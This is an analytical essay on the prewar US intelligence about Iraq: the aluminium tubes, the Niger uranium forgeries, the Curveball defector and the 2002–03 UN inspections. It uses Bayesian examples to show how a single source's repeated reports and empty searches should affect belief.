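Early in 2003 the CIA reported that one of the tubes had spun at 90,000 revolutions a minute for two hours. In May, after the invasion, it corrected the time to 65 minutes and disclosed that it had run 31 tests, in which only one tube reached that speed without apparent damage. Three others spun slightly faster and lost their shape. The Energy Department's specialists had not taken part in the tests. When Senate staff asked the CIA's centrifuge analyst why, he replied, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to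 prove". The specialists wanted a safety margin of about 20 percent, because a rotor has to run for years, and concluded that the tubes would have failed in a real plant.

Kaufmann writes that analysts at the CIA and the Energy and State Departments doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found instead that the CIA was the main advocate of that theory throughout. Kaufmann also traces the claim to Iraqi defectors, whereas the committee describes reports on Iraq's purchasing and a seized shipment. These corrections matter for judging the officials, because a president who repeated the theory was following his chief intelligence agency, not ignoring it. Tenet, the CIA's director, testified that he first heard of the dispute in mid-September 2002, about seventeen months after it began. If so, he could have given Bush only the CIA's side until then.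 The committee could not determine what Bush had read, because the White House refused to hand over his daily intelligence briefs.

### The leak and the television interviews

On 8 September 2002 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that Iraq was seeking the tubes and that American officials believed they were for centrifuges. Vice President Cheney and Condoleezza Rice discussed them on television that day. Rice said the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Her claim was close to what CIA analysts had written in April 2001, but in June 2001 they had added that rockets were a possible, if less likely, use. Neither Rice nor Cheney told viewers that the government's centrifuge specialists disagreed.

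Five days later the newspaper mentioned the dispute and reported an official's assurance that the best experts, at laboratories such as Oak Ridge, supported the CIA. Energy Department officials, including the head of the department's intelligence office at Oak Ridge, told the committee that the great majority of their experts did not support the CIA's view. On 16 September the CIA gave its evidence to a team of outside contractors, who endorsed the centrifuge theory the next day without discussing it with the Energy Department.

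### The secret estimate and the public paper

Senators who expected to vote on war within weeks asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, and the agencies produced one between 12 September and 1 October. The drafters took the main text on the tubes from a CIA paper. The estimate contained a new joint judgement that Iraq had begun to rebuild its nuclear programme after the inspectors left in 1998. Most agencies expected, with only moderate confidence, that Iraq would have a bomb between 2007 and 2009.

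The Energy Department rejected the argument about the tubes but agreed, for other reasons, that the nuclear programme was restarting. It had earlier cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, Saddam's meetings with nuclear scientists and the reports about Niger. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted neither the argument about the tubes nor the conclusion that the programme was restarting. Its analysts believed that Saddam still wanted a bomb, but saw no "compelling case" that he was carrying out an organised plan to get one, and refused to guess when he might succeed.

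The Senate committee sided with the State Department after checking the other evidence. The magnets were probably for missiles. CIA analysts found nothing to support the claim that Iraq had recently moved many nuclear scientists back to its atomic energy commission. The estimate also treated the price of the tubes, up to $17.50 each, as a sign of their importance, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for similar ones.

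On 4 October the CIA published an unclassified paper, which the National Security Archive (2004) lists as the public version of the estimate. This is slightly misleading, because a CIA analyst had started work on the paper in the spring, months before anyone ordered an estimate. Its main judgements nevertheless followed the secret ones closely, except where the agencies had expressed doubt or disagreement:

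| Subject | Secret estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "We judge", "we assess" | Often plain statements of fact |
| Tubes | The Energy and State Departments explain at length why they disagree | Some specialists think the tubes are for conventional weapons; no agency names |
| Nuclear programme | The State Department sees no compelling case that it has restarted | Most analysts believe it has restarted |
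| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, but "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Drones | Most agencies think they are probably for biological weapons; Air Force intelligence thinks they are mainly for reconnaissance | Only the majority view |
| Uranium from Africa | Iraq is "vigorously trying" to get it; the State Department finds this "highly dubious" | No mention |

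Kaufmann counts forty caveats or dissents that the administration kept secret. The total includes both qualifying phrases and formal disagreements, so some omissions were much more serious than others. The public paper mentioned the argument over the tubes, but readers could not tell from it that the doubters included the government's main centrifuge experts.

The intelligence officer responsible for the paper told the Senate committee that he had dropped "we judge" and "we assess" for stylistic reasons, according to an article carried by Global Policy Forum. He said he was unsure whether the intelligence agencies or the government as a whole would publish the paper, and "we" would have made no sense in a government document. The committee pointed to an unclassified paper from 1998 that conveyed uncertainty without using "we", in phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". His explanation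 may be sincere, but it does not explain why the paper left out the dissents.

By February 2003 the dispute was public enough that Secretary of State Powell acknowledged it in his speech to the Security Council. He said that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, and argued that they were too precisely made for rockets.

### What the inspectors found

Analysts in Washington had only been able to argue about the tubes, but inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, could investigate in Iraq. At the Nasser factory they found Iraqis making propellant and warheads, with 13,000 finished rockets in stock. Many of the old tubes had corroded, and the staff expected to run out of good ones within twelve to eighteen months. An Iraqi engineer said the new tubes were specified so precisely because a ministry had told the engineers to improve the rocket without changing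 its basic design. Since they already had the other parts, they tightened the tube's specifications. The inspectors checked the files and found that each time the engineers had asked the ministry for a tighter specification, a matching request had gone out to suppliers.

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The inspectors did not rule out a centrifuge, but said that adapting the tubes for one would take skilled people years. American analysts rejected the finding in assessments, most of them written for a few senior officials. The Senate committee later agreed with the inspectors, and judged that the intelligence available before the war had already pointed to rockets.

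### Uranium from Niger

The Niger claim began in October 2001, when a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq several tonnes of uranium. A second report, in February 2002, included the supposed text of the contract and put the amount at 500 tonnes a year. The uranium would have been yellowcake, a concentrate made from ore. State Department analysts doubted the story from the start, because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's mines and would have noticed such a large shipment. Analysts at other agencies thought the sale was possible.

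When Cheney asked about the reports, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador who knew Niger, to find out more. Wilson came back believing the reports were unfounded. But he also reported that a former prime minister of Niger had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999, suspected that it wanted uranium, and let the matter drop. Most analysts therefore thought the trip made it slightly more believable that Iraq had approached Niger, while the State Department thought it confirmed that a sale was unlikely. The CIA never briefed Cheney on Wilson's findings.

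In the October estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to buy uranium, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered an overstatement. Staff formatting the document in a hurry misplaced the State Department's dissent about 60 pages away, in an annex on the tubes.

Within days the CIA warned the White House against using the intelligence agencies' own claim about uranium. Speechwriters had put the claim into a speech that Bush was to give in Cincinnati on 7 October. The CIA sent a fax asking them to remove the sentence. When a softer version appeared in the next draft, Tenet telephoned the deputy national security adviser and said that the president should not be a "fact witness" on this. In a second fax, the CIA explained that the evidence was weak, that one of the two mines had flooded and the French controlled the other, and that Iraq already had plenty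 of uranium. Bush gave the speech without the sentence.

Two days later, an Italian journalist brought copies of the documents behind the story to the American embassy in Rome, having got them from a source who wanted 15,000 euros for their publication. A State Department analyst noticed an odd-looking stamp on them. The same stamp appeared on a companion document about a joint military campaign by Iraq, Iran and others against the world's major powers, which the analyst found "completely implausible". He offered copies to colleagues at other agencies. A CIA officer apparently took a set, filed it and told nobody, so the agency's Iraq analysts had still not seen the documents when the State Department analyst wrote to them on 13 January 2003 that the contract was probably a hoax. They first saw the documents on 16 January.

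In his State of the Union address on 28 January, Bush said that the British government had learned that Saddam "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". An earlier draft had presented this as something the United States knew. Robert Joseph, a White House official, had discussed the passage with Alan Foley of the CIA, and they settled on citing the British because Britain had already published its claim. Tenet received a copy of the speech but did not read it.

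The United States gave the documents to the IAEA on 4 February, with a note that it could not confirm the reports. By 3 March the inspectors had established that the documents were forgeries. Kaufmann notes that one bore the supposed signature of a minister who had been out of office for eleven years.

Kaufmann claims more about what the White House knew than this record supports. He writes that the CIA investigated in February 2002 and told the White House that the story was not credible and the documents were forgeries, but no American agency had the documents until October. Wilson may have added to the confusion, since he was the source of a *Washington Post* article suggesting that he had recognised the documents as forgeries. He later told Senate staff that he might have "misspoken", because he had never seen them.

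Kaufmann also says that Foley told Joseph the story was not credible. Both men told the committee that they had discussed only how to protect secret sources. They had an interest in remembering it that way, but the committee found no evidence that contradicted their account.

The CIA clearly warned the White House in October that the evidence was weak, but it was inconsistent afterwards. It approved milder wording on African uranium for a White House paper on the day of the Cincinnati speech, and in mid-January 2003 it listed the reports as another sign that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. Its analysts still thought in January that Iraq was probably looking for uranium. Bush's sentence was therefore poorly supported, but Kaufmann goes too far in calling the story "known to be false". In July 2004, Lord Butler's inquiry in Britain even judged the sentence well-founded, because British intelligence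 had other reports about the Iraqi visit of 1999.

A genuine attempt to buy yellowcake would not have brought Iraq much closer to a bomb, because it already had about 550 tonnes of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA inspected every year, and no working plant to enrich any of it. CIA analysts valued the Niger reports because they thought uranium could only be for a nuclear programme, whereas Iraq could have used tubes and magnets for ordinary weapons.

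### Who could answer in public

Levi (2004) observed in *Technical Difficulties* that critics of the prewar intelligence mostly blamed either the CIA, for turning suspicions into firm conclusions, or the administration, for exaggerating what the CIA told it. The tubes involved both failures, since the CIA overstated its case to policymakers and officials then presented that case to the public without the objections. The agencies had produced papers on both sides, so the White House could choose which side to publish without inventing anything. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* records that officials played down the dissents on the tubes, and that some later papers, including the CIA's analysis of Iraq's weapons declaration that December, omitted the State Department's doubts about Niger.

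Opponents of the claims inside the government could not freely rebut them in public. Rice could discuss the tubes on television, but an Energy Department analyst who did the same to explain why she was wrong would have disclosed secrets. Senators who had heard the dissents could not quote them. Analysts could leak, but Kaufmann points out that leakers risk retaliation and that the public trusts an anonymous source less than a named official.

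Secrecy also kept experts from correcting one another. In January 2003 CIA analysts asked rocket engineers at the Pentagon about the tubes. The CIA's centrifuge analyst said he had not told the engineers how thick the tube walls were, because they lacked the clearance, but the engineers remembered being told. One engineer advised the CIA to ask the Italians about their rocket. The analyst denied hearing this, but said he had already asked twice and received no information.

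The government had good reasons to hide how it tracked Iraq's purchases, but it had already discussed the tubes publicly, and naming the departments that disagreed would not have exposed any source. The White House released the dissents in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

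## Curveball and the mobile laboratories

No American had seen the trucks in which Iraq was supposed to be making biological weapons, whereas American experts could measure the aluminium tubes. Almost all the evidence for the trucks came from one man, yet no agency dissented when the October 2002 estimate presented them as fact.

The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq gives the fullest account of how this happened. President Bush appointed the commission, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, and it reported in March 2005. Its staff could read the articles on Iraqi weapons in the president's daily briefs, which the White House had refused to give the Senate.

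### One defector in Germany

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi who called himself a chemical engineer, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum, according to historian John Prados's *The Record on Curveball* (2007). He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had worked on germ factories built into trailers. By his own account, summarised on the blog Musings on Iraq (2011), the Germans interviewed him nearly twice a week for a year and a half. He said Iraq had built seven of these units, three of which had started production, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *ISG Investigation of Iraq’s Reported Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Capability* (2004). He also claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident killed twelve workers.

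The story was plausible. Iraq had hidden a large biological programme from inspectors until 1995, and moving production onto trucks would have been a sensible way to hide another. Inspectors had also found Iraqi military papers that discussed "mobile fermentation".

The Germans would not let the Americans question the source, code-named Curveball. He spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans wrote his words down in German, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) translated them back into English. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA sent out almost 100 reports from him. Its officers never tried to find out whether he had held the job he described. They told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit", and that a source was valid if analysts believed his information. CIA analysts did examine the information and found it detailed, technically sound and consistent with what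 they already thought, but they could not tell from this whether he had seen any of what he described.

The agencies' language became firmer as the reports accumulated:

| Date | Judgement |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Iraq is "probably continuing work" on biological agents |
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source" suggests that Iraq has made them, but the agencies "cannot confirm" it |
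| October 2001 | CIA analysts judge that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | Tenet tells senators "we know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
| October 2002 | The estimate concludes with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons, and cites multiple sources for the mobile units |

Over the whole period the agencies gained only three more informants on the subject, and each provided one report. The estimate also described Curveball as "credible". The word apparently meant that his designs were technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy.

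### The warnings and where they stopped

The only American official who met Curveball before the war was a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA. In May 2000 he examined Curveball for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, which might have supported the story of the accident. The result was inconclusive. The specialist noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. Early in 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. The CIA's analysts knew about both warnings but kept their confidence in him. Analysts at other agencies never saw the German messages.

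These warnings concerned Curveball's drinking and behaviour more than his facts. Satellite images were a more serious problem. He had described trailers driving in and out of a site called Djerf al-Nadaf, and in 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that a wall blocked their route. CIA analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. They could have used the same reasoning to dismiss almost any image that contradicted him. When nobody could find the trucks, the CIA wrote in a memorandum that inspectors' "years of fruitless searches" indicated that Iraq had hidden them well.

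In the autumn of 2002 Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, had lunch with a BND representative and asked for access to Curveball. Drumheller says the German told him that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that Germany would deny this if asked officially. According to Tenet's memoir, which Prados cites, the German later said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Drumheller says he told three CIA offices. He thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agency had other evidence.

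An aide to the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, called a meeting on 19 December to settle the question. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball. She pointed out that his information improved while he needed German help to settle, and that he became less helpful once he had the right to stay. A CIA weapons analyst replied that his reports were accurate and that another source corroborated them. The aide regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and largely adopted her view in his summary, though he mentioned "legitimate questions" about the source. He knew how much depended on the answer, and later said that without Curveball the agency would have had one other human source "but not much more".

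Drumheller says that in late January he crossed Curveball's material out of a draft of Secretary of State Powell's speech. He says he also told McLaughlin in person that Curveball could be a fabricator, and raised the problem with Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin remembers no such meeting, and Tenet remembers the call but says they did not discuss Curveball. The surviving messages partly support Drumheller. On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify the information and that the source was "problematical". The WMD Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form, but found that CIA officers expressed them less sharply in writing and to senior managers. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about them.

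The specialist who had met Curveball put his doubts in writing on 4 February, the day before the speech. The deputy head of the CIA's Iraq weapons task force replied that the war would happen "regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". The Los Angeles Times published the reply in *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability*. The official later said he had been trying to calm a friend who had raised the same objections many times, and that he knew about the coming war only from newspapers. He took no further action on the warning.

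### Powell at the Security Council

On 5 February 2003 Powell addressed the Security Council with Tenet sitting behind him. He played recordings of Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs, and held up a small vial to show how little anthrax had closed the US Senate in 2001. Later in the speech he discussed the tubes and Zarqawi. He said, "Every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources," according to the White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003).

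Powell had no photographs of the mobile factories, so he showed drawings based on the informants' descriptions. He said "we know what the fermenters look like", but the drawings could show only what the informants had described. He said Iraq had at least seven factories with two or three trucks each, which makes between 14 and 21 trucks, and spoke of "perhaps 18 trucks that we know of". He concluded that "there can be no doubt that Saddam Hussein has biological weapons".

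Powell had tried to avoid this kind of mistake. He spent days at CIA headquarters going through the evidence. His department's intelligence bureau listed 38 weak or unsupported items in one draft, and the drafters removed or corrected 28 of them. But Powell depended on the CIA and the DIA to tell him which informants were unreliable. He told the Council that other sources had corroborated Curveball, and described four informants in all:

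| Powell's description | What the agencies had |
|---|---|
| A chemical engineer and eyewitness who supervised a factory | Curveball |
| A civil engineer in a position to know | One report from an asylum seeker in June 2001; he took it back in October 2003 |
| A third source in a position to know | One report; the WMD Commission discussed him only in the secret version of its study |
| An Iraqi major who had defected | One report; the DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |

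The major was the only one of the three supporting sources who had already been discredited when Powell spoke. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown, had introduced him to the DIA. The agency issued a notice that he was a fabricator but did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it, an omission it later corrected. Analysts were using the report again by July 2002, and it went into the October estimate. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings on Powell's speech but did not realise that the notice was about the major.

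The evidence seemed stronger still when others repeated it. Powell had called only Curveball an eyewitness, but Bush, in remarks archived by The American Presidency Project, attributed the seven factories to "firsthand witnesses".

### Why a hundred reports can count as one

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether reports are independent. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the trucks exist, or odds of 1 to 4. An informant then says he has seen them. The analyst thinks such a report would turn up 60 percent of the time if the trucks existed and 20 percent of the time if they didn't, so it is three times as likely if they exist. Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability, therefore triples the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. If three more equally reliable informants, who have never met the first or heard his story, say the same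 thing, each report triples the odds again, raising them to 81 to 4, or 95 percent.

If the first informant makes all four reports, however, the last three multiply the odds by only about one. He is about as likely to repeat his description of the trucks if he made up the story as if he is telling the truth.

| Reports so far | All from separate informants | All from one informant |
|---|---|---|
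| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 43% |
| 4 | 95% | 43% |

The figure in the right-hand column would still be close to 43 percent after a hundred reports. It might rise a little if Curveball's story held up under hard questioning, and it should fall if he contradicted himself.

Powell's four informants were different people, and the CIA later found no sign that the exile group had coached Curveball. But each informant's report was weak evidence, because an asylum seeker gains from having something important to tell. If he would tell such a story 50 percent of the time when it was false and 60 percent of the time when it was true, his report multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If the analyst ignores the major and gives the other three informants this value, the probability that the story is true rises from 20 percent to 30 percent.

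The agencies also counted Curveball's statements more than once. McLaughlin's aide noted in his summary after the December meeting that several allied services had judged the core of the reporting reliable. Those services were all assessing the same man's story. The WMD Commission saw a similar danger in the president's daily briefs, where frequent articles on one subject seem to confirm one another even when they all rely on a single source.

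Other support in the aide's summary was independent of Curveball but proved little. Satellite images confirmed that some buildings stood where he said, but Henoch objected that this showed only that Curveball had been there. American contractors had also replicated his design and found that "it works". The exact nature of that test is still unclear, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* A working design shows that Iraq could have built such trucks, but a liar with some engineering knowledge would also have described something that worked.

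### The trailers and the confession

In April and May 2003, coalition forces in Iraq found two trailers fitted with tanks and pipes. The CIA and the DIA said in a joint paper that May that the trailers were probably mobile germ factories. Curveball looked at photographs and picked out parts similar to those he had described, so the agencies were again using him to confirm his own story. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected within days. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built only to make hydrogen.

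American analysts in Iraq also looked for the people Curveball had named. Those he said had worked on the project denied knowing anything about it, and its supposed designers had never heard of him. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the project began. His family said he was abroad at the time of the 1998 accident, and by January 2004 the CIA had travel records that confirmed this. When CIA officers finally interviewed him that March, he could not explain the wall, which was six feet high. The agency withdrew his reports in May 2004.

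By then some of its analysts had been calling the reports "all false" for seven months. The CIA's inspector general found that managers had wanted to wait until the Survey Group finished and they could question Curveball themselves. That caution was reasonable, though the agency had shown much less of it before the war. Analysts told the commission that managers also waited because they worried about how a retreat would look to the CIA's leaders and the White House. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, analysts who argued that the agency should admit its mistake lost their jobs.

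Curveball admitted in a February 2011 interview that he had made the story up (Chulov and Pidd, *Defector admits to WMD lies that triggered Iraq war*, 2011). "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime," he said (quoted in Arab News, *Iraqi defector fabricated WMD intelligence*, 2011). The CIA had suspected that he wanted permanent asylum. That motive fits better with Henoch's observation that Curveball became less helpful once he could stay, and he had an obvious reason to claim the nobler one. According to DefenceTalk, he also said that he had backed down when the Germans confronted him with a denial from his former boss, and that they went on taking him seriously. His word is the only evidence for this, but if it is true, the Germans had strong grounds to reject his story before the war.

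## The inspections of 2002 and 2003, when finding nothing did not count

When Powell addressed the Security Council on 5 February 2003, UN inspectors had been in Iraq for ten weeks and could look for what he described. UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, searched for biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei's IAEA searched for nuclear work. They found very little. Vice President Cheney and Defense Secretary Rumsfeld argued that the lack of findings was no reason to doubt the weapons existed, and Rumsfeld suggested it might even count against Iraq.

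### What the inspectors did and found

The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the final totals:

| | UNMOVIC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 731 | 237 |
| Sites | 411 | 148 |
| Sites that no inspector had visited before | 88 | 27 |

Blix said in late January that Iraq had let the inspectors in everywhere they asked to go, promptly in all cases but one (UN News, *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'*, 2003). They arrived without notice and entered presidential sites and private homes. In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix added that his teams had seen no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew in advance where the inspectors were going.

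Interviews went worse. Inspectors asked to question 54 Iraqi scientists in private but managed to question only 14. Many of the others refused to talk without an official or a tape recorder in the room. Blix said after the war that the nature of the regime cast doubt on everything Iraqis had told his staff.

The main discovery concerned the Al Samoud 2, a missile that had flown farther in tests than the 150 km the Security Council allowed. Iraq had declared the missile and argued that it was legal, but gave way when a panel of experts disagreed. Inspectors then supervised the destruction of between 50 and 72 of the missiles (published counts differ). On 7 March, Blix (2003) said in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks." The inspectors also found 14 empty rocket warheads that could carry chemical weapons, illegally imported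 missile engines, and at most a litre of a chemical used to make mustard gas.

Governments gave the inspectors tips. One led to a private house with old papers on enriching uranium with lasers, and others led to places with nothing illegal in them. Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. His teams looked for the germ trucks but found mobile food-testing laboratories and workshops. They used ground-penetrating radar to look for underground factories and found none.

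The IAEA could also look for traces, because instruments can detect radioactive materials at a distance. Its staff sampled air, water and soil, and in three weeks drove a radiation detector some 2,000 kilometres around the country. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that industry at most Iraqi sites had deteriorated badly over the previous four years. In the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he also thought it unlikely that the aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, and he reported "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme.

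Neither man declared Iraq innocent. Iraq had never shown what became of many of its old weapons, and one of its own documents suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix warned the Council not to "jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he would not rule out the possibility. The list of missing items had not shrunk by the time the inspectors left.

Both men asked for more time. In an IAEA statement in January, ElBaradei said he should be able to give credible assurance about the nuclear programme within a few months, which he called "a valuable investment in peace". Blix said in March that the key remaining disarmament tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". He presented his plan for those tasks on 19 March, after his staff had left Iraq (UN News, *Outlining disarmament tasks for Iraq, Blix laments lack of time for inspections*).

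### How officials answered

On 15 January, after Blix and ElBaradei had reported no "smoking gun", Rumsfeld told reporters that the lack of new evidence "could be evidence in and of itself of Iraq's non-cooperation" (*DoD News Briefing*, 2003). He said that Iraq was skilled at deception, and that inspectors had succeeded in the past by talking to defectors, not by "running around peeking under every rock". He also complained that if the inspectors had found something, opponents of war would have said that inspections were working and should continue. He had a point, since some opponents would have wanted more inspections whatever happened.

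Rumsfeld said that the burden of proof lay on Iraq. This was a correct reading of the UN resolutions, and Blix agreed that it was not the inspectors' task to find the evidence Iraq owed them. But Iraq could have failed to meet its obligations without having weapons, just as a company that cannot produce its receipts may have broken accounting law without stealing anything. Officials often inferred from Iraq's failure to meet its obligations that it had weapons, without giving a further reason.

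Cheney went further on 16 March, three days before the war, in NBC News' *Interview with Vice-President Dick Cheney* (2003). "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong," he said, adding that the IAEA had "consistently underestimated or missed" what Saddam was doing. The interviewer, Tim Russert, asked him to imagine Saddam handed over his nerve gas, anthrax and all his records, and let his scientists leave the country. Cheney replied that even after a "complete and total" disclosure, Americans would have to assume Saddam would be "right back in business" the next day. The only acceptable outcome he could think of was for Saddam to disarm and leave.

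By the time of the 2002 and 2003 inspections, the claim that Iraq was a mortal threat had become unfalsifiable, because its defenders accepted no possible finding as evidence against it. If inspectors found weapons, that would show Iraq was dangerous, and if they found none, that would show Iraq was hiding them. Cheney predicted that even if Iraq gave up all its weapons, it would make more. His prediction had some basis, since the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. But UN resolutions already addressed this risk by requiring monitoring to continue after Iraq had disarmed, so that inspectors could raise the alarm if a programme restarted.

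### What an empty search is worth

The rule for revising probabilities after Curveball's reports also applies after a search that finds nothing. Suppose an official is 80 percent sure that Iraq has a weapons programme. Suppose also that inspectors would miss a real programme 30 percent of the time and never report one that did not exist.

If 100 countries were in Iraq's position, the official's estimate implies that 80 would have a programme and 20 would not. Inspectors would find the programme in 56 of the 80 and miss it in the other 24. They would find nothing in 44 countries, the 24 with missed programmes and the 20 without one, so the official's belief that Iraq has a programme should fall to 24 out of 44, or about 55 percent. A second, independent search of those 44 countries would miss about 7 of the 24 programmes. About 27 countries would then have passed both searches, and the official's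 belief should fall to about 26 percent.

| Empty searches | Inspectors miss 30 percent of programmes | Every empty search counts as concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 55% | 80% |
| 2 | 26% | 80% |
| 3 | 10% | 80% |

If p is the believed probability that a weapons programme exists before a search, and m is the chance that the search would miss a real programme, the probability after an empty search is pm / (pm + 1 − p). Since m is at most 1, the result is at most p, so on these assumptions an empty search can lower belief in a programme or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

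The right-hand column describes someone who attributes every empty search to successful concealment. That person sets m at 1, in effect assuming that the inspectors had no chance of finding anything, so belief stays at 80 percent however long they look. This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it should say before the search that the result will not matter.

Rumsfeld's remark in January was about cooperation, and it holds only if Iraq had weapons, because a country without any has none to show inspectors, however well it cooperates. Anyone who infers guilt from the empty search must already assume that the weapons exist. Kaufmann lists this circular logic among his signs of threat inflation.

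It can be reasonable to suspect a site more after an empty search if other evidence turns up at the same time, such as a line of trucks leaving the night before, but the added suspicion then rests on the trucks. Powell claimed to have such evidence, including satellite pictures of what analysts took for decontamination trucks at a munitions depot that Iraq had supposedly cleaned up. Blix told the Council that the two pictures of the depot were taken several weeks apart, and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

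The best-known defence of the administration's reasoning is Rumsfeld's saying that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". He used it at a NATO *Press Conference* (2002) in June 2002, while talking about threats in general, and said he had studied past cases in which intelligence agencies learned of important events as much as 13 years late. The saying was sensible when applied to Iraq at that time, because there had been no inspectors there for more than three years and hardly anyone else had been able to look. It became much weaker once inspectors had spent months searching, because finding nothing is evidence of absence when a search had a fair chance of finding something.

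A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence when inspectors are unlikely to miss what they are looking for, and the chance of missing something differed a great deal between weapons. Kaufmann points out that uranium enrichment plants are large and cannot be moved, while chemical and biological production can be small and mobile. If inspectors would miss an enrichment plant 10 percent of the time, someone who was 80 percent sure of a nuclear programme should be only 29 percent sure after one empty search. If they would miss germ laboratories on trucks 90 percent of the time, someone who was 80 percent sure the laboratories existed should still be 78 percent sure after the same search.

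The 968 inspections were also not independent tests. If Iraq's laboratories were mobile, a second visit to a factory would miss them for the same reason as the first, just as Curveball's later reports added little to his earlier ones. Nobody could calculate the true odds in 2003. But the inspectors' results were strong evidence on the nuclear claim, which mattered most to the case for war, and much weaker evidence on the biological and chemical claims.

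Kaufmann writes that the IAEA's inspections left virtually no doubt that Iraq had no nuclear programme. ElBaradei was a little more cautious at the time. He was still investigating magnets and Iraq's foreign purchases, and spoke of a thorough assessment "in the near future".

### The surprise of 1991

Cheney based his attack on the IAEA on a real event. He told Russert that before the 1991 Gulf War, when he was defense secretary, experts had estimated that Iraq was eight to ten years from a bomb. After the war, he said, it turned out to have been one or two years away. Other officials told the same story with different numbers. Rumsfeld said the prewar estimate was at least five to seven years, and President Bush said inspectors had found that Iraq was six months from a weapon.

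Kaufmann disputes the story. Evidence the IAEA collected after the war indicated that Iraq had been at least eighteen months, and probably four to five years, from producing enough enriched uranium for one bomb. It had installed eight of the ninety machines planned for its first electromagnetic enrichment plant, and they worked at about a fifth of the expected efficiency. It had finished one of the 120 centrifuges it needed for a trial cascade. Saddam had also ordered a crash programme in August 1990 to build a single bomb from reactor fuel, but inspectors found all the fuel still there. They later removed it from the country, so Iraq could not have tried this again in 2002.

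Kaufmann concludes that the prewar estimates were basically accurate. He is probably right about the dates, but forecasters can give a reasonable date without knowing what is going on. Inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme only when they seized Iraqi documents in September 1991. Officials exaggerated how close Iraq had come to a bomb, but they were right that it had hidden a large effort.

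The episode was still a poor reason to dismiss the IAEA in 2003. Before the Gulf War, the agency's inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared. Afterwards they had the right to go anywhere. By the end of 1992 they had destroyed or disabled most of Iraq's nuclear equipment, and by early 1994 they had taken its bomb-usable material abroad. When they left in 1998 they believed they had missed nothing significant, and the Iraq Survey Group's later findings support them. Even without those findings, Cheney could have known in March 2003 that ElBaradei's inspectors had far greater powers than those of the 1980s.

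The history of Iraq's biological weapons gave officials a better argument. Iraq had hidden its programme until 1995, and it obstructed searches until 1998. In his last report to the Council, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) said that Iraq had declared nearly all the weapons that inspectors destroyed in the 1990s, and that neither his staff nor their predecessors had made a significant find for many years. He offered two explanations, that Iraq had destroyed its weapons or that it had hidden them well, and did not choose between them. In March 2003 it was therefore still reasonable to suspect that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but not to be certain of it.

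### Why Iraq could not prove its innocence

Many people doubted that a government with nothing to hide would behave as Iraq did. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) attributes this behaviour to the lack of a safe option. Admitting more about its old programmes would confirm that Iraq had been lying and make an end to sanctions less likely, but sanctions would also stay if it kept denying. By the winter of 2002, a new admission could also have strengthened the American case for war.

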